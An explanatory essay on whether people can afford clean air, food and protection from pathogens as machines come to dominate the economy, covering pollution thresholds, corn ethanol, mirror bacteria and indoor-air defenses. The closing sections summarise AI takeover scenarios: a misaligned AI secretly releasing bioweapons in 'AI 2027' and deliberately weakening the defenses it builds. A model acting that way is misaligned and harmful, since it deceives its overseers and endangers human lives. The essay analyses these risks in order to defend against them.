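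The memo addressed such objections in advance, stating that appeals to rights and morality could be used against nearly every World Bank proposal for freer trade. Many governments accepted rights as a limit on trade in this case. An amendment to the Basel Convention, in force since 2019, forbids the rich countries bound by it from exporting hazardous waste to poorer ones.

Pollution can become concentrated in poor neighborhoods without anyone planning it. Land near these neighborhoods is cheap, which attracts polluting plants. The plants then lower house prices, which attracts people who can't afford to live anywhere else.

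### How poor can people become before they lose clean air?

The same logic applies within an economy where machines earn most of the income. Let *w* be the share of their income that people would give up for clean air, *h* the cost of clean air as a share of all output, and *s* the share of all income that goes to people who need the air. They can buy clean air as long as *w·s* is at least *h*. The benefit-cost ratio *B* is *w/h* when people receive all the income (*s* = 1), so they stop buying clean air when *s* falls below 1/*B*.

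EPA's central estimate of the benefit-cost ratio for the Clean Air Act's first twenty years is 42. At that ratio, people would have kept paying for clean air until their share of income fell to about 2.4 percent. At the low end of EPA's estimates, they would have stopped at a much higher share. The last column below assumes that people's total income stays the same while the rest of the economy grows.

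| Benefit-cost ratio | Income share at which people stop buying clean air | Doublings of the economy until then |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (central estimate, 1970–1990) | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 10.7 (low estimate, 1970–1990) | 9% | 3.4 |
| 3 (low estimate, 1990 amendments) | 33% | 1.6 |

In that column people lose clean air even though their income stays constant, because the smoke and the cost of removing it grow with the economy. They would presumably spend a larger share of their income on clean air as pollution increased, which would postpone the loss, but they can't spend more than all of it. If clean air costs 0.4 percent of output, people who together receive less than 0.4 percent of total income can't buy it even with everything they earn. With a constant income, they would reach that point after about eight doublings of the economy.

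The calculation also assumes that a person with half the income will pay half as much for clean air. Studies that compare countries often find that willingness to pay falls faster than income. If halving a person's income cut their willingness to pay by 65 percent, the 2.4 percent threshold would rise to about 8 percent in an economy of constant size.

### Rights, regulation and misleading averages

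The threshold applies only where victims have to buy their own protection. If they have a right to clean air, the polluter has to buy their permission, and a poor person can refuse just as a rich one can. People also keep the same vote when their share of income falls. American law further weakens the link between income and protection. EPA may not consider cost when it limits common pollutants, and its analysts have given every American life the same value regardless of income. Southaven's neighbors also didn't need to outspend Musk to get into court, because Earthjustice represents its clients free of charge. Its statement *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such lawsuits "often a last resort".

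These protections depend on officials and judges to enforce them, and wealth can influence officials. Southaven had the right laws in 2025, but the regulator exempted the plant, which ran for more than a year. A right protects people best when they have some power to make the government honor it. If machines did all the work and paid all the taxes, a government could lose much of its reason to listen to people.

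Where people do have to pay, a benefit-cost ratio of 42 makes them look safer than they are, because it averages the cheapest cuts in pollution with the most expensive. In the Clean Air Act example, successive $1,000 filters on a 100-ton chimney catch 90, 9 and 0.9 tons of soot. If the neighbors would pay $1,000 to avoid each ton, the first filter saves them $90,000 worth of harm and the second $9,000. A third would save only $900, so they don't buy it. The benefits of the first two filters together are about 50 times their cost, which makes it look as if the neighbors could lose 98 percent of their income share before giving up on clean air.

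But if their share falls to a tenth, the second filter is worth only $900 to them and they stop paying for it. Ten tons of soot then escape instead of one, and the air gets ten times dirtier even though the average ratio still seems to leave a wide margin. The neighbors keep the first filter until their share falls to about a ninetieth.

National figures also average over rich and poor. A family living on one full-time wage of $21 an hour has about $44,000 a year, roughly half the income of a typical American household. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, a neighborhood of such families starts out about halfway to the threshold. It would also struggle to collect the money. If clean air is worth $1,000 to each of 10,000 households and costs $1 million in total, $100 from each would pay for it. But any household can keep its $100 and breathe the same air, so without a government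 to collect the money, the neighborhood may well raise nothing.

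## Corn ethanol: machines and people competing for farmland

The United States turns more than a third of its corn harvest into ethanol, an alcohol that refiners mix into gasoline. Car engines therefore compete with people and livestock for the same crop. The extra demand makes food more expensive, which can harm people without poisoning them, because the poorest buyers may have to eat less. Several writers expect that in a machine economy, machines will outbid people for land and energy on a far larger scale.

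### The fuel mandate and the harvest

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005 and expanded in 2007, requires refiners and fuel importers to supply a set volume of renewable fuel each year. Each gallon of ethanol carries a credit, and a company that blends too little must buy credits from one that blends more. Since 2015, conventional biofuel, nearly all of it corn ethanol, has generally been allowed to meet up to 15 billion gallons of the yearly requirement, and EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) keeps that figure for 2026 and 2027.

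EPA expects the supply of conventional biofuel to fall short of 15 billion gallons and other biofuels to make up the difference. The main obstacle is that most American gasoline already contains 10 percent ethanol and few stations sell stronger blends. Ethanol producers want a nationwide market for E15, a 15 percent blend, and were still pressing Congress for a deal in early December, according to AgWired's *Ethanol Stakeholders Push Congress for E15* (2026). EPA has proposed that other refiners make up all the fuel it recently excused small refineries from supplying, according to AgriNews' *EPA proposes reallocation of SRE volumes* (2026).

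Refiners would buy a lot of ethanol even without the mandate, because it helps gasoline burn well and has replaced MTBE, an additive that leaked into drinking water. In 2012, when drought ruined much of the corn crop, several governors asked EPA to suspend the mandate. EPA refused, estimating that a suspension would lower corn prices by only about 1 percent.

The US Department of Agriculture expects the 2026 corn harvest to be 15.9 billion bushels, of which 5.65 billion, or 36 percent, will go to ethanol plants (AgriNews, *USDA projects tighter crop ending stocks*, 2026). At this year's yields, growing that much corn for ethanol takes 12.7 million hectares, nearly the area of England. Eight 56-pound bushels contain about a year's calories for one person, or can make enough ethanol to fill one 22-gallon tank.

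By that measure, the ethanol crop contains enough calories for about 700 million people. The real loss of food is much smaller, because about a third of the grain comes back from the distillery as livestock feed, and much of the rest would otherwise have gone to animals.

### How demand for fuel raises food prices abroad

When ethanol plants bid up the price of corn, farmers plant more of it and less of other crops. In 2007 American farmers planted 19 percent more corn than the year before and about 15 percent fewer soybeans. Livestock farmers who can't afford corn buy wheat, which makes bread more expensive. Because grain trades on a world market, importers in Egypt pay more too.

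The increase in grain prices hurts most where people buy plain grain and spend much of their income on it. If a family spends half its income on grain and the price rises by 20 percent, it must spend another tenth of its income to eat the same amount. An American family hardly notices, since the corn in a box of cereal costs a few cents.

Roberts and Schlenker (2010), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, estimated the size of the effect for corn, wheat, rice and soybeans together. They used the weather's effect on harvests to estimate how buyers and farmers respond to prices. A bad harvest raises prices for reasons unrelated to demand, so the resulting change in consumption shows how buyers respond. It also runs down stocks and raises the price farmers expect next year, so the later change in production shows how farmers respond.

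Both responses are weak. In a follow-up, Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012), in *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, found that a 1 percent rise in price cuts consumption by 0.05 percent and raises production by 0.11 percent. The American mandate takes about 5 percent of the calories in the four crops, so prices have to rise until lower consumption and higher production together free up that 5 percent:

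5 / (0.05 + 0.11) ≈ 31 percent

About a third of the diverted calories then come from people and animals consuming less, and the rest from extra production. If a third of the calories return as feed, the price rise falls to about 20 percent. The result depends heavily on how much consumption and production respond to price, and both responses are small. If both were twice as strong, the price rise would be half as large.

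### Ethanol's part in the 2007–08 price rise

World prices of traded foods rose 56 percent between January 2007 and June 2008. Riots broke out in many poor countries, and Haiti's prime minister lost office. Estimates of how much biofuels contributed ranged from almost nothing to most of the increase.

Donald Mitchell, an economist at the World Bank, gave the highest estimate of biofuels' effect on food prices in his 2008 paper *A Note on Rising Food Prices*. He calculated that higher energy costs and a weaker dollar explained 25 to 30 percent of the increase since 2002. He attributed most of the remaining 70 to 75 percent to biofuels and their consequences, in which he included low grain stocks, speculation and export bans. Edward Lazear, chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Senate in May 2008 that American ethanol explained about a fifth of the past year's rise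 in corn prices but only about 3 percent of the rise in world food prices.

Mark Rosegrant (2008) of the International Food Policy Research Institute used a model of world farming to compare actual biofuel growth after 2000 with slower growth based on the 1990s. In the model, the faster growth accounted for 30 percent of the rise in grain prices through 2007. The share was 39 percent for corn and about 21 percent for rice. Catherine Hausman, Maximilian Auffhammer and Peter Berck (2012) looked only at land that had switched to growing corn for ethanol, and found that the switch raised the 2007 corn price by 24 cents a bushel, less than 10 percent.

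Mitchell's figure is probably too high, because he attributed to biofuels everything that energy and the dollar don't explain. India and Vietnam restricted rice exports to protect their own consumers, and would have had some reason to do so without ethanol. John Baffes of the World Bank and Tassos Haniotis of the European Commission concluded in 2010 that biofuels had had a smaller effect than people first thought. Lazear's 3 percent is too low, since corn is a small part of the food index and he left out most of the effect on other crops. Rosegrant's 30 percent is the most believable of these figures for grain, because he accounted for those effects without blaming ethanol for every export ban.

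Ethanol now uses nearly twice as much corn as in 2007–08, yet the expected farm price of $4.60 a bushel is lower than the price then, adjusted for inflation. Farmers had time to raise yields and plant more land. The speed of the growth in demand therefore probably mattered as much as its size, which is a bad sign for people competing with a machine economy that might double its demand every year or two.

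### Robots that bid for land

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec argued in his 1999 book *Robot* that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and push prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) quotes the passage, which compares people to South America's marsupials, which mostly died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. The comparison leaves out people's ability to own land and pass laws. Moravec did expect laws to help, perhaps for a long time, because governments could tax the robots and support people in style. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec proposed that robot companies pay taxes to the people who live where they settle.

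Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) model this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*. Output is Y = F(K, H + M), where K is capital, H is human labor and M is machine labor that can perfectly replace human labor. Adding machines makes labor more plentiful, so wages fall, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. If people can produce more capital as easily as more machines, capital grows to match and wages recover. Workers then earn a shrinking share of a growing economy but are no poorer than before.

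Adding machine labor makes workers poorer if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. If output is Y = T^(1/3) · L^(2/3), where T is land and L is all labor, human and machine, then multiplying L by eight quadruples both output and the rent on each hectare but halves the wage. An hour's wage then rents only an eighth as much land as before. Even if wages held steady, workers could lose because the land under their homes became more expensive.

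Korinek and Stiglitz expect the early stages to look harmless. Machines at first need resources like silicon that people hardly use, and people benefit from cheap goods. But machines get cheaper to produce every year, while a person needs about as much food and space as ever. As machines multiply, they push up the price of land and energy. The human population could then shrink even if nobody starves, because many people may decide that they can't afford children.

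*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Absolute disempowerment can result from competition for land and energy, or from neglect of the supply chains that serve people once serving machines pays better.

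*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots gain legal rights and become most of the world's consumers and voters. In one region after another, solar panels on farmland earn more than crops do. People protest but are outnumbered, and most people starve within a few years of the end of farming. Nobody in the scenario intends to kill anyone until machines put down the violent protests.

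### Corn and solar panels on the same hectare

Solar panels already earn far more per hectare than corn. The average American cornfield should yield 179.6 bushels an acre this year, or 444 a hectare. *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Mark Bolinger and Greta Bolinger, 2022) found that a typical American solar plant with panels that follow the sun generates 394 megawatt-hours an acre each year. The table uses an assumed electricity price of $40 a megawatt-hour. Its rents are rough figures for Iowa cropland and for what solar developers commonly offer.

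| Per hectare and year | Corn | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 444 bushels | 974 megawatt-hours |
| Revenue | about $2,040 | about $39,000 |
| Energy for machines | 28 megawatt-hours, as ethanol | 974 megawatt-hours |
| Rent to the landowner | about $670 | about $2,500 |

A solar company can't outbid corn growers by as much as the 19-fold gap in revenue suggests, because building a hectare of panels costs more than half a million dollars. The gap in rents is closer to four-fold. A hectare of corn contains a year's calories for about 56 people, so outbidding the solar company would cost each of them only about $44 a year. If robots made panels almost free and electricity kept its price, the company could bid nearly all its revenue for the land, and the cost would rise to about $700 a person each year. Someone at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day lives on about $1,100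 a year. Cheap panels would probably also make electricity cheaper, unless machines' demand for it grew just as fast.

The energy figures are more reassuring. Solar panels supply about 35 times as much energy per hectare as ethanol, so a machine economy would have no reason to run on corn. Panels on the land that now grows corn for ethanol could generate almost three times as much electricity as the United States uses. At today's scale, machines could therefore get all their power from a small part of the farmland.

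### Getting rich from land and shares

Landowners gain when land prices rise. The average price of Iowa farmland went from about $3,200 an acre in 2006 to $8,700 in 2013, partly because of ethanol. If people own the land that machines need, they can charge a high rent and use the money to buy food.

This works only for people who own farmland, and most people don't. Many poor farmers also buy more food than they sell. Maros Ivanic and Will Martin (2008) of the World Bank estimated that the rise in food prices between 2005 and 2007 pushed about 105 million people into poverty in low-income countries, even after counting what farmers gained.

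Landowners may also sell. Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons: people may be less patient than machines, and machines may earn more from the same land. Suppose a field earns $1,000 a year in rent. An owner who discounts future rent at 5 percent a year values the field at $20,000, while a buyer who discounts it at 2 percent values the field at $50,000. Both would accept a price of $30,000, but the seller's grandchildren would then have to rent land.

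Shares in the robot companies are easier to spread widely than farmland, and even a tiny slice of an enormous economy could be a fortune. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, doubts this for two reasons. If the economy grows mostly in areas such as online services while food stays scarce, food prices can rise as fast as the shareholders' wealth. And companies grow by reinvesting their earnings, so a company that pays dividends to people may lose out to one with no human owners that pays none.

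Pueyo's second objection exaggerates how quickly companies without owners would win. A company that pays out a small part of its earnings as dividends falls behind slowly. Shareholders who still had influence over the law could use that time to have companies without owners taxed or banned. So land and shares protect people only while courts enforce their property rights against much richer and more capable opponents, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge.

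### Putting the panels in deserts

Deserts get more sun than Iowa and grow almost no food. At American solar output per hectare, supplying the roughly 20 trillion watts humanity now uses would take about 180 million hectares of panels, less than a fifth of the Sahara. The world has about 2.8 billion hectares of barren land, most of it desert, so energy use could double nearly four times before panels filled that land.

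The next doubling would need another 2.8 billion hectares, but the world has only about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. Four doublings take more than 90 years at 3 percent annual growth, but would take only four years in an economy that doubled every year. Machines might by then get their power from reactors, the sea or space, but at that rate deserts alone would only briefly delay competition with people for farmland.

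Developers often choose farmland over desert for solar panels because it is flat, drained and close to power lines and customers. If panels were built only in deserts, countries without deserts would also depend on their neighbors for power. Keeping panels off fields therefore requires either a government willing to forbid them there or transmission cheap enough that developers don't want the fields.

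### Reserving land for food

Some governments already reserve land. China requires its farmland to stay above a "red line" of 120 million hectares, and it stopped approving new corn ethanol plants when food prices rose in the mid-2000s. India guarantees food directly by entitling about two-thirds of its people to subsidized or free grain. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a human "reservation", made up of land and permanent rights to energy that people may not sell. A government could instead tax land rents and pay people an income that rises with the price of necessities. The tax would do little harm to production because landowners can't reduce the supply of land in response.

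All of these measures require a government that answers to the people who need the food. The ethanol mandate is an example of what can happen when it doesn't, since American corn farmers vote and lobby in Washington and hungry people abroad don't. A government that depended on machines for its taxes and its army might disregard its own citizens' need for food in the same way.

The amount of land that people need depends on how many of them there are, and the total amount of land is fixed. So as long as machines stay on Earth and need land, reserving a hectare for people lowers output by the same share however rich the economy becomes. In the formula with land and labor, reserving a fraction *f* of all land lowers output by a fraction 1 − (1−*f*)^(1/3). The table applies this to the roughly 13 billion hectares of land without permanent ice, treating every hectare as equally useful to machines.

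| Land reserved for food | Share of land | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Enough corn for everyone's calories, at American yields | 1% | 0.4% |
| All present cropland | 12% | 4% |
| All present cropland and pasture | 37% | 14% |

If growth fell by the same percentages, a human-centered owner would be about 97, 75 or 37 percent as large as its rival after ten doublings. The formula probably overstates these losses, because it gives landowners a third of all income, several times what they earn today. If their share were 5 percent, reserving all present cropland would reduce output by about 0.6 percent. People wouldn't want to live on corn alone, but they could eat mostly plants and give up most of today's pasture and cropland without going hungry, because livestock use all of the pasture and eat much of what grows on the cropland. They could give up more if they learned to make food without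 farms.

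## Mirror bacteria and clean indoor air: the cost of defending against pathogens

A pathogen copies itself, whereas a factory has to keep emitting smoke to keep the air dirty. If each infected person infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection, without any further effort by whoever released the pathogen. Computers and robots can't catch diseases, so a growth maximizer can leave out disease protection entirely and could use disease as a weapon without risking its own machines. The offense-defense balance, meaning how expensive defense is compared with attack, therefore probably matters more for disease than for any other hazard.

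Clean indoor air would protect people from many pathogens at a modest cost. It would not protect crops or wild plants, and the threat to them is a large part of why some biologists fear mirror bacteria.

### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made them, and evolution can't produce them because it works in small steps and would have to flip every molecule at once.

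In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should ever make mirror bacteria. Some of them had previously had the long-term goal of creating such bacteria. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Two of the scientists later wrote in Think Global Health that creating the bacteria could become possible within 10 to 30 years. AI that speeds up laboratory research could make this happen sooner.

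The main fear is that mirror bacteria could evade the immune system, which recognizes germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Mirror molecules have the wrong shape. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body normally clears them. If it barely detected mirror bacteria, they could multiply unchecked and kill. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Scientists know less about the immune systems of plants and insects, but these seem to have similar weaknesses, so the same mirror bacteria might infect people, livestock and crops.

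Mirror bacteria might also have few enemies in soil and water. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. A 300-page technical report that accompanied the warning raised the possibility of "severe ecological disruptions" and of extinctions among vulnerable plants and animals (quoted in McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*).

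Adamala and colleagues say only that they can't rule this out. There is no living mirror organism to study, so their evidence comes from mirror molecules and general knowledge of immunity and ecology. Most of them were skeptical of the danger when they started.

One reason to doubt the danger is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues answer that it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. Ting Zhu, a biochemist whose laboratory builds mirror-image molecules, argued in a 2025 essay in *Nature* that living mirror organisms are still far off and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues also want that work to continue, so much of the disagreement is about which research to restrict.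 The case against making a whole organism is strong even if the chance of disaster is low, because the damage might be irreversible and other methods can provide most of the benefits.

### What researchers and governments had agreed by late 2026

Researchers agree unusually widely on this point. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, said that nearly everyone considers mirror life "a very, very bad idea" (Tom Ireland, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026). In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. But no government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was right at this stage, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

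The strongest official step so far came on July 20, 2026, when the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy against research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognize and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't yet stop privately funded work. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

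Rules like these can also weaken defenses against pathogens. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Huxiu reported that forty projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, fears that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

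A ban on mirror bacteria would have to work better than the ban on ozone-destroying gases. Foam makers in China violated that ban for about six years and did little damage, because the harm depended on how many tons they released. But a single laboratory could do irreversible harm by making mirror bacteria once. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life, but detection after a release might come too late.

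### Clean air, masks and vaccines

An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if the number falls below one. Defenders can therefore end an outbreak without preventing every infection. If each case would normally lead to three more, preventing just over two-thirds of infections is enough.

Many respiratory infections happen indoors, where exhaled particles build up. In a room with well-mixed air, the concentration of germs settles at about the rate at which people exhale them divided by the rate at which clean air is supplied, so doubling the supply roughly halves the dose that everyone else inhales. Clean air can come from outdoors or through a filter, and ultraviolet lamps have a similar effect by killing germs in the room. None of these methods depends on identifying the germ. Filters catch particles whatever their handedness, and ultraviolet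 light damages genetic material of either kind, so both should work against mirror bacteria in indoor air.

Conventional germ-killing lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers aim them at the space above people's heads. Newer far-UVC lamps use a wavelength that barely penetrates skin and could shine on the whole room. In a room-sized test chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that far-UVC lowered the concentration of airborne bacteria by 98 percent, the same reduction as replacing all the air 184 times an hour. Far-UVC lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms that use them need ventilation to remove it.

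The measured effect of ultraviolet lamps outside the laboratory varies widely. During a measles outbreak in Philadelphia in 1941, about 13 percent of susceptible children caught the disease in schools with the lamps, compared with 54 percent in schools without them. Later school trials found much smaller effects, probably because children also infected one another on buses and at home. In Peru, Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a hospital ward to caged guinea pigs, which breathed no other air, and found that ultraviolet lamps cut the share infected with tuberculosis from 35 percent to 9.5 percent. When Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested lamps in Australian nursing homes, respiratory infections were about 9 percent less common, a difference that could be due to chance, although a second analysis found a clearer drop of 12 percent.

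The lamps clearly kill germs, but they prevent infections only in rooms where people would otherwise get infected. The effect of a few lamps in a building is therefore a poor guide to what lamps in nearly every room could do, and nobody has run a trial across a whole town.

Masks work anywhere, as long as people wear them. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in a trial of 600 villages in Bangladesh with more than 340,000 adults. Mask use rose from 13 to 42 percent, and Covid cases with symptoms and confirmed antibodies fell by 9.5 percent. If the effect grew in proportion to use, everybody wearing these simple masks would prevent about a third of cases. Reusable respirators with tight seals and good filters can block more than 99 percent of particles and cost a few tens of dollars. They are uncomfortable, so they suit emergencies, when workers could wear them to keep power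 stations and food deliveries running.

Early detection leaves more time to hand out masks. Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed a network of American hospitals that would sequence all the genetic material in samples from some emergency patients, which can reveal germs that nobody was looking for. They estimated that the network would cost $400 million to $800 million a year, or one to three dollars per American, and would typically detect a new virus similar to the one that causes Covid after about 79 infections nationwide. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak at 100 cases instead of 10,000 gains about 20 days.

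Vaccines take longer. Regulators authorized the first Covid vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments and vaccine makers have since adopted a target of 100 days. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that meeting it for Covid would have saved about 8.3 million lives. Vaccines might do little against mirror bacteria, though, because they rely on immune responses that mirror molecules don't reliably trigger. Fast production also depends on countries sharing samples. WHO members haven't finished the part of their pandemic treaty that covers sample sharing and now aim to do so by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

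### What the defense would cost

Piers MacNaughton and colleagues (2015) calculated that doubling the supply of outdoor air to American office workers would cost less than $40 per person a year in every climate they studied. For 8.3 billion people, $40 each is $332 billion a year, or about 0.28 percent of world output, which is now roughly $120 trillion. If the economy grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.03 percent.

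The estimate is too low for a full defense. It covers only one building per person, and most of the world's homes and many of its schools have no ventilation system to turn up. Even where there is one, doubling the air supply at best halves the dose. The second row of the table uses an assumed budget five times as large to allow for homes, lamps, respirators and sequencing.

| Cost per person a year | World total | Share of output now | Share after tenfold growth |
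|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0.33 trillion | 0.28% | 0.03% |
| $200 | $1.7 trillion | 1.4% | 0.14% |

This is a fixed cost because the number of rooms and people doesn't grow with the economy. By the formula for fixed costs, a human-centered owner who paid $200 a person would end up about 98.6 percent as large as its rival. While people do the work, the expense may pay for itself. MacNaughton and colleagues valued the extra productivity from fresher office air at about $6,500 per worker a year. That figure is based on tests of decision-making and is probably optimistic, but even a hundredth of it would cover the cost.

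### Crops and wild nature

Filters cannot clean the air over a wheat field. Adamala and colleagues considered antibiotics designed for mirror bacteria, crops bred to resist the bacteria, and mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. Some local protection might work, but they concluded that these measures could prevent only a fraction of the harm, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's soils, forests and oceans faster than the bacteria spread and evolved.

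Growing food under cover would be one form of local protection. At American yields, about 148 million hectares of corn would supply everyone's calories. If a sealed greenhouse cost $100 a square meter, roughly the price of a good commercial glasshouse, covering that much land would cost about $148 trillion, or 15 months of world output. If the world economy grew tenfold, the same project would cost about six weeks of output. The cost could be several times higher, because a real diet needs more land and a greenhouse that keeps bacteria out for decades is much harder to build than an ordinary glasshouse. People might also have to live in fully enclosed settlements.

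So an economy that had already grown rich could probably feed people through an ecological collapse, but today's economy could not build the greenhouses in time. The greenhouses would protect only the crops inside them, and no known measure would save most wild plants and animals.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

A growing economy lets both attackers and defenders spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side gains when both budgets rise together. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, rising budgets favor the attacker at first and the defender later.

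In the cyberattack model, a computer system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs D of them. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. The numbers below assume 10 flaws and equal effort by both sides.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
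|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides spend little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more ways in. Once spending is high enough, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the attacker's extra effort is wasted.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, full defense at any one point must stop the attack there. Second, a defender with enough money must be able to cover every point. Third, a defender who spends less must leave some points poorly covered. Fourth, the attack must fail if it is stopped at every point, but do real damage if it succeeds at one. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors get in one another's way. In a simple model where each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles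 the number that get through.

They left pathogens to future work, but the conditions suggest an answer. The world has a limited number of rooms, and lamps and filters can eventually cover nearly all of them. If so, defending people indoors remains a fixed cost however much a rival spends on new germs. Each vaccine, however, works only against particular germs, and an attacker may be able to invent new germs faster than defenders can make vaccines. Vaccines are therefore closer to missile defense, a proportional cost, because the defender's spending would have to rise with the attacker's. Outdoors, no realistic budget would let the defender cover everything, so more spending on both sides may keep helping the attacker.

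The model also doesn't fully fit pathogens, because a germ that gets into one unprotected town can spread to the next, while a software flaw stays one flaw. But if defenses keep each case from causing more than one other, the outbreak dies out even with some gaps in coverage.

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) makes a broader argument from long-run rates of death in conflict, which show no clear trend despite enormous changes in technology. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that deaths don't measure the balance. O'Keefe is right, since countries may fight less often because their weapons have become more destructive. Past conflicts were also fought mostly with weapons that, unlike pathogens, couldn't reproduce.

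### AI in biology

Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on difficult practical questions about work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 answered 44 percent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties.

Having knowledge doesn't guarantee laboratory skill. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to attempt laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The experiment used models from mid-2025, so the results don't show how much current models, which are much more capable, would help. AI may also help trained biologists more than beginners.

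The July 2026 policy in the United States mostly leaves AI alone. It allows purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign organization on a government list takes part. A White House office will convene a group to monitor the field, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. Anyone who wants to turn a design into an organism still needs DNA, and companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences. But the new American screening rules cover only federally funded scientists, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

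### Can defensive technology keep people safe from AI?

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for "defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technology faster. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists biodefense among the main branches of this approach. Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of the forecast's two endings, a misaligned AI secretly infects nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and then kills most of them within hours.

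In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objected that the forecast gives the attacker enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defenses about the same. If an AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI could put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. Buterin guessed that better air could cut transmission 4-fold, instant testing and quarantine 3-fold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles, in which one case can lead to as many as 18 others.

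Multiplying the reductions assumes that every measure reaches everywhere infection spreads. If each one reached only 90 percent of the occasions for infection, independently of the others, the combined reduction would be about 11-fold. At 60 percent it would be less than 4-fold, enough to stop a germ like the original Covid virus but not measles. The individual guesses could also be wrong, and the nursing home trial is a reason to doubt how much a partial installation can achieve.

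Buterin doesn't promise that people would come through a biological war unharmed, but the risk that an attack would partly fail could still deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, builds its strategy around the same idea, which works best against a rival that fears retaliation.

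Buterin's case holds only if local authorities control their own physical security, the attacker cannot hack all their defenses at once, and the attacker has not persuaded people that defense is unnecessary. In an interview with Wiblin, he also described a worst case in which whoever makes one sudden discovery pulls far ahead and takes over everything.

Critics in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* think the conditions would fail. Abram Demski pointed out that in the forecast, all the best AIs belong to one misaligned coalition, so the defenses would come from the attackers, who could build them badly. As a check, Tom Davidson suggested asking the AI for its 50 best defense ideas and comparing them with a list from human experts. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant, just as the public can't agree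 on whether AI companies are behaving responsibly.

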